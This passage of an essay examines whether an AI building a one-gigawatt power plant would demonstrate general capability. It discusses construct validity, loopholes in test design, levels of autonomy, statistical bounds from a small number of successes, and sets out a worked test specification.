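There is now partial evidence on some of these steps. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that AI can now learn at least some unfamiliar puzzles as efficiently as people. In January 2026, however, Cotra still listed learning on the job among the weaknesses of AI agents. Robot production has grown rapidly, but the robots remain slower than people. The cost step, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered the least likely, is hard to test before an AI can do the full range of human work.

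Even if we treat the first three steps as certain, the probabilities of the remaining seven multiply to about 10%. But several of those steps matter much less for a single power plant, which could be slow and expensive to build and wouldn't require a worldwide expansion of chipmaking, so the forecast is a poor guide to when AI might build one.

### What to watch for

Cotra's timetable can first be checked around 2028. If AI agents still can't keep research going without people by the end of the decade, her later dates will probably prove too early as well. To track progress in robotics, she would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids, and how well general-purpose robots cope with changes around them. If that last ability didn't improve at all, she would lengthen her forecast for the robot route.

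Lee would shorten his forecast if humanoids improved faster than he expects, especially in cost and ease of repair. He also says a rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Shipments in 2026 are arguably the beginning of such a rise. But robots that greet visitors at a theme park don't replace the workers he has in mind, so growth in logistics and manufacturing, which Counterpoint expects in early 2027, would be stronger evidence.

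Cotra and Lee would interpret some evidence differently. Vedomosti reports that Samsung plans to fully or almost fully automate its factories by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI agents supervising them. If Samsung got most of the way there with specialised machines and a few human attendants, Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would see the outcome he predicted, in which people remain essential. If humanoids steadily replaced the attendants as well, that would be evidence against Lee.

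Testing Lee's argument requires a better measure than shipment figures, which count a robot in a showroom as much as one that works all night. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot has proposed one, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. A hundred robots that each worked ten hours at 40% of the benchmark would score 400 hours. Manufacturers would also have to publish how many hours people spent repairing the robots.

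## Would building a power plant prove general capability?

If an AI system built a one-gigawatt plant, and good records showed that people contributed very little, that would prove the system could build that plant on that site. The claim that it has general capability goes further, and psychologists have worked for about seventy years on what such claims require.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the "construct", the quality the benchmark's designers wanted to measure. A construct is usually something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, reasoning or general capability.

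Construct validity matters when a tester has no definite measure of the quality in question and must rely on indirect signs. Some uses of a test don't depend on it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that an employer who gives a block test cares only whether the score predicts something useful, not whether the worker can manipulate blocks. If the test is a sample of the job, good performance may be all the tester wants.

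A power plant can be either kind of test. It is a sample of the job for a utility that wants electricity, and needs no interpretation. But it is only an indirect sign of general capability, because other things could explain a successful build.

Cronbach and Meehl show how to deal with rival explanations. They imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If further studies find that the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale but are almost unrelated to career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. If an AI built a power plant, the rival explanations for its success would include specialised software, a huge budget and skilled contractors. Good rules would make an AI unlikely to pass because of one of these rather than general capability.

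How much a pass would prove depends on the rules of the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance before the test that a system is generally capable. If the rules are so loose that a narrow system with a good contractor would pass as often as a general one, a pass leaves the chance at 20%. If the rules are strict enough that a general system would pass half the time and a narrow one only 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance to about 71%. A failure under the strict rules lowers it only from 20% to about 12%, because even a general system would often fail.

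Failure on ARC-AGI-3 was more informative than success because ordinary people could solve the puzzles. Hardly anyone expects an ordinary person to build a power plant, so failing to build one is weak evidence against general capability.

AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, so a power plant would at least be unusually realistic. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), even a well-supported claim about a capability does not establish how a system will do in practice. With a power plant, we would have the reverse problem of inferring a capability from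 how the system did in practice.

The word "general" is also ambiguous. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including doing many predefined tasks, being trainable for any task, and coping with data that was absent from training. They warn that without clear goals, researchers can easily decide after an experiment that it supports all sorts of claims. Whoever runs a power-plant test should therefore write down beforehand what claim it is meant to support.

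### Passing without general capability

A company might build a system that can only put up the same 150-megawatt solar farm on flat, dry land. Seven of these farms would make a gigawatt. The design and schedule would never change, and most of the permit applications would need only new names and maps.

Building the plant would be some evidence of general capability, because real projects rarely go to plan. A supplier goes bankrupt, or a survey finds a protected tortoise, and software that can only follow the standard procedure gets stuck. Adams and colleagues argued similarly that, in the coffee test, preparing for every kitchen would take more work than building a capable robot. That argument is less convincing for a power plant, because a developer can choose an easy site, and a desert has fewer surprises than a stranger's kitchen.

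Bean and colleagues describe the same weakness in a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The remedy for a power plant test is to draw the site and the technology at random after the company has handed over its system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends private test questions for much the same reason.

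An AI with poor judgement could also pass if it had unlimited money. It could order three different transformers in case two were wrong, or knock down a bad substation and start again. Human developers also spend money to reduce risk, and keeping spares is normal for a utility. A spending limit is therefore fairer than a ban on waste, provided that it covers computing and abandoned work as well as the finished plant. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes fixed accounting rules of this kind, which include the minutes that human operators spend, so that a bigger budget isn't mistaken for greater ability.

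Money also buys more attempts. A system with a 10% chance of completing a project at any one site would have an 88% chance of at least one success if its owner tried 20 independent sites. Companies would have to register every attempt in advance, or the public might hear only about the successes.

The test is hardest to interpret when the AI uses contractors. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online service that pays people to do small jobs, as "General Non-AI". The service can handle a wide range of tasks, but the ability belongs to the people who do them. An AI that gives the whole job to an engineering firm is similar.

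Choosing a competent contractor takes far less ability than doing the contractor's work, even though people reasonably say that a developer who hires contractors built the plant. For example, people say that Georgia Power built two reactors, although it relied on Westinghouse and then Bechtel.

A workable rule would let the AI buy panels, cables and standard transformers on the same terms as anyone else, but would count the time outsiders spent on design, advice or problem-solving as human decision-making. The boundary would still be blurry, since buying a transformer includes buying its manufacturer's engineering work, and the sales staff will advise customers on which one to choose.

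### Failing despite general capability

An AI might be able to build a power plant but never get the chance, just as a pianist without a piano still knows how to play. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition that fits such cases, under which a machine-learning system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The framework also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it).

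An AI might fail to build the plant because it can't get a permit. If a county refuses every solar farm, or refuses this one because an AI applied, the refusal doesn't measure the AI's ability. But winning over a zoning board is part of a developer's job, and an AI that keeps being refused permits that human applicants get has a weakness. The organisers could declare an attempt void if officials would also have turned down a human team, and count it as a failure if the application was poor. Or they could supply a site that already has its permits, which would save years but remove much of the negotiation from the test.

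The AI might also lack robots good enough for the work. Morris and colleagues think physical skills make a system more general but should not be a condition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out motor skills and touch in order to measure a mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. By either standard, an AI that planned and managed everything could be generally intelligent and still fail a test that banned human manual labour. People who care about what AI can do in the physical world have good reason to keep the ban. Both groups could use the same project if the organisers allowed people to do physical work under the AI's direction, recorded all of that work, and didn't present the result as evidence about robots.

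The law requires a licensed engineer to sign the important drawings, and an AI can't be one, so each team would need a person to do it. An engineer who is liable for a drawing will want to check it, and may find mistakes that the AI missed. One solution is to let the engineer approve or refuse a drawing and give reasons, but not redesign it. The record should include the number of refusals as well as the hours, because an AI that needs forty attempts to get a drawing approved has had a lot of help from the engineer.

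A system may also fail because of how it tends to behave. Burnell and colleagues treat such propensities, including willingness to take risks, as separate from ability. An AI too cautious to commit to a site would fail even if all its plans were sound.

### Does the test measure a person or an organisation?

No one could build a one-gigawatt power plant alone. Vogtle's two reactors took roughly 75,000 person-years of work. Passing the test would therefore mean matching an organisation, so an AI could fail it and still match any individual person.

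Whether this is a flaw depends on the definition of general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They distinguish this human-level AI from "economy-level" AI, which can do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Building a power plant is a better test of economy-level AI.

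Chojecki defines AGI by results and rejects the emphasis on individual cognition. He thinks many coordinated agents are more likely to achieve AGI than a single model, and suggests looking to societies and civilisations to understand how intelligence progresses. Some AI systems already work as organisations, like the one in which more than 1,000 subagents wrote a prototype operating system. A project that needs an organisation is a natural test for such a system.

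Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may not be separable. They admit that, oddly, this makes the same model seem more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. On a building site, the tools might include a fleet of cranes and a database of old projects. The fairest comparison is with a human organisation that has the same equipment and money.

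### A result that comes late

A developer who started a plant in 2027 might finish it in 2032. The test would give no score before then, and the AI that chose the site would be long out of date. Morris and colleagues prefer to describe several levels on the path to AGI instead of one endpoint, much as engineers describe levels of automation in cars.

Small complete projects are better evidence than partial credit for a half-built plant, because each has to end with a plant that works. Vogtle's builders completed a great deal of work while the project ran years late, and a good design doesn't show that its author can coordinate thousands of deliveries. Solar power suits this approach much better than nuclear because solar plants can be built at almost any size.

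The organisers could also grade how much the AI did. Morris and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy:

- At level 0, people do everything without AI.
- At level 1, AI is a tool for minor parts of the task.
- At level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when someone asks.
- At level 3, it is an equal collaborator.
- At level 4, it leads, while people give guidance or do some of the subtasks.
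- At level 5, it is fully autonomous.

An AI that runs a project through directed labour would be at about level 4. If AI reached level 2 on one solar farm and level 4 on a similar one three years later, that would be measurable progress, even though neither would be a full pass.

### Should real-world use be a condition?

Morris and colleagues argue that a system should count as AGI if it demonstrates that it can do the required tasks, whether or not anyone puts it to work. They reason that law, custom, ethics and safety can all keep a capable system out of use. A definition based on how many workers AI has replaced would partly measure those obstacles.

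Cotra's own milestone, self-sufficient AI, also depends on deployment, but in Planned Obsolescence she calls this "a feature rather than a bug". She expects companies to automate as soon as AI can do the work, so anyone who expects a long delay has a real disagreement with her about the future. Ability alone would not meet her milestone, because if everyone died while people were still running the power plants, the AI systems might struggle to make the robots they needed to maintain the grid. She allows that they might find a creative solution.

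Each view is right for a different purpose. Imagine a country with an AI that could run any power-plant project and a law that forbids it to. A safety official deciding who may have access to the model needs to know what it could do, because people can break or repeal the law, so Morris and colleagues' view is the right one there. Cotra's view is right for working out how many electricians the country will need next year, or whether the lights would stay on without people, because the answers depend on the machines that are actually in place.

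Morris and colleagues also consider how systems perform in practice. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "expert" on the quality of its pictures, but say it may be only "competent" in use, because most people can't write the prompts that produce its best images. They want tests to resemble tasks people value in real life.

A trial power plant falls between the two positions. It involves real construction, so it needs some outside permission, but for one site rather than a whole industry. A supervised trial could therefore settle a good deal about potential but much less about self-sufficiency, because one plant doesn't supply the robots and spare parts that would keep all the others running.

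### Testing abilities one at a time

The main alternative to testing for one large outcome is to test abilities separately. Hendrycks and colleagues use a leading theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten areas, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". In 2025 they gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories. Its total was 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but their scores show how uneven a model's abilities can be.

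A finished power plant could easily hide a gap in an AI's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "capability contortions" for the ways an AI uses its strengths to cover for its weaknesses. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may reread an enormous file of notes every time it starts work. If this kept construction going, the finished plant would look the same as one built by an AI with an excellent memory.

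Hendrycks and colleagues think this workaround fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Cotra is more hopeful that good records would let AI agents finish very long projects. Building a power plant would be the better test of this disagreement, because if an AI with no long-term memory finished one, it would be hard to argue that the workaround fails on long projects.

A total score can hide gaps as well. An AI with full marks in nine areas and zero for memory would score 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. Chojecki combines his own ten scores with a weighted geometric mean, which gives a lower total when the scores are uneven. With equal weights, nine scores of 100% and one of 10% have an ordinary average of 91% but a geometric mean of 79%. If the last score is zero, the geometric mean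 is zero.

The AI Capability Indicators of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cover nine areas on scales from 1 to 5. They include manipulation and robotics, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out, so they are more relevant to a building site. The published ratings are out of date, since they refer to models such as GPT-4o, but the scales are still useful. On the problem-solving scale, an AI at level 3 can solve a problem described in everyday language, while one at level 4 can look at a complicated social situation and identify what needs solving. Exams mostly test the level 3 skill, but a developer needs the level 4 skill, for example to work out why a landowner has stopped answering the phone.

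Separate tests make it much easier to find out why an AI failed. If the AI doesn't get the plant built, that result alone doesn't show whether it misread a drawing, forgot a promise or trusted the wrong supplier. Separate tests also cover abilities that the project may never require, such as judging music or following the plot of a film.

A large project tests whether the abilities work together for years, among people with their own interests, when mistakes are expensive. Burnell and colleagues accept that cognitive tests can't replace trials of the complete job, and that researchers still have to establish how each ability relates to real-world performance. A few building projects run by AIs whose ability profiles are already known would help establish this.

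### How little one success proves

Even with perfect rules, one plant is a sample of one. Let *p* be the chance that a system completes a project of a certain kind. If the projects are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

A system whose true success rate was below the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of such a perfect record.

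| Successes in a row | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

After a single success, we can't rule out a success rate as low as 5% at the usual standard of evidence, though that doesn't mean the rate is probably that low. Ten successes out of ten would rule out rates below 74%, while nine out of ten would rule out only those below about 61%. AI researchers often neglect this kind of uncertainty. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

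The formula also assumes that the projects are comparable and independent. Ten solar farms in the same desert, with the same supplier and weather, provide less evidence than ten independent trials. Variety helps to test generality, but it leaves fewer trials of each kind. If an AI completes five solar farms and five gas plants, the bound is 74% for an even mixture of the two, but only 55% for either kind alone.

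Repeating the full test would be expensive. At the EIA's prices, ten one-gigawatt solar plants would cost about $15 billion, and ten nuclear plants of the same size would cost about $83 billion.

### A worked specification

The rules below show one way to combine the answers to these objections. Nobody has proposed this exact test, and most of the limits are arbitrary.

| Part of the test | Rule |
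|---|---|
| Claim | The AI can take unfamiliar energy projects from an empty site to a working plant, while people supply only labour and signatures |
| Entry | The company registers every attempt and hands over its system before it learns the sites |
| Plant type | The organisers draw it at random for small projects; the AI chooses it for the gigawatt |
| Output | One gigawatt net, at the meter where the plant joins the grid |
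| Budget | 1.5 times what a human team would spend, including computing, robots and abandoned work |
| Deadline | 1.5 times what a human team would need; the clock stops while officials or the utility consider a complete application |
| Outside help | The AI may buy standard goods; design work and advice count as human decisions |
| Human hours | Observers log decisions, directed labour and legally required signatures separately |
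| Comparison | A human team without AI builds matching small projects under the same rules |
| Void attempts | Officials refuse a permit for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the application |

The company would probably want to update its AI during a project that lasts for years. The organisers could allow updates that the company also gives to ordinary customers and forbid updates made specifically for the test.

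Leaving the plant type open lets the AI show judgement, but it would probably choose solar, where mistakes have smaller consequences. Fixing the type makes comparisons fairer. The specification picks the type at random for the small projects, where comparison matters most, and lets the AI choose it for the final plant.

The acceptance test has to suit the technology. A gas plant could pass by running at one gigawatt for 72 hours, with a correction for the weather. A solar farm can't do that, so it would have to reach one gigawatt under an agreed level of sunlight and then deliver enough energy over a year. At a capacity factor of 25%, a one-gigawatt farm should produce about 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and the pass mark could be 90% of that, or about 2 billion. The year of operation would also show whether the AI can maintain what it has built.

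Observers should count the three kinds of human time separately. Suppose the logs for a solar farm show 600,000 hours of directed labour, 1,500 hours for signatures and 400 hours of decisions. The decisions make up less than 0.1% of the total, yet someone might have spent one of those hours rejecting a site that floods every spring. Observers should therefore record what each decision changed as well as how long it took.

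People running the test could adapt Chojecki's method for judging how far an AI improves itself without help. He scores separately who proposes a change, who carries it out and who checks it. If an AI proposed every step of a building project, and machines did 20% of the work and half of the checks, equal weights would give an autonomy score of 57%. Publishing the three separate scores too would be wise, since the average alone doesn't show that people did most of the building.

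The observers should not work for the company, because if a large prize or a government contract depended on the result, the company would have a strong reason to describe human decisions as directed labour. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argues that a test's validity also involves the social consequences of using its scores.

Having a human team build a second one-gigawatt plant for comparison would cost another $1.5 billion, so under the specification the human team builds only the smaller plants. For each pair of similar sites, a coin toss decides which site each team gets. Comparing the one-gigawatt plant with the records of recent plants would give weaker evidence but cost much less.

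The AI would build plants of three increasing sizes, and the test would stop if it did badly at any of them. The costs here assume solar at $1.5 million per megawatt, which is probably too low for the smallest plants.

| Size | Number of projects | Total cost | Lower bound if all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 megawatts | 10 | $75 million | 74% |
| 50 megawatts | 3 | $225 million | 37% |
| 1 gigawatt | 1 | $1.5 billion | 5% |

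The human team's matching plants would add $300 million, for a total of $2.1 billion. The ten smallest plants would provide the best evidence of reliability for about 4% of that total, and they could be finished years before the one-gigawatt plant.

All of these projects are still power plants. To learn whether the ability extends further, the organisers could give the same AI a job that has little to do with electricity, such as running a farm for a season or reopening a closed school. They could also test its abilities separately before it starts. If it built every plant but failed at running the farm, those scores might help explain why.
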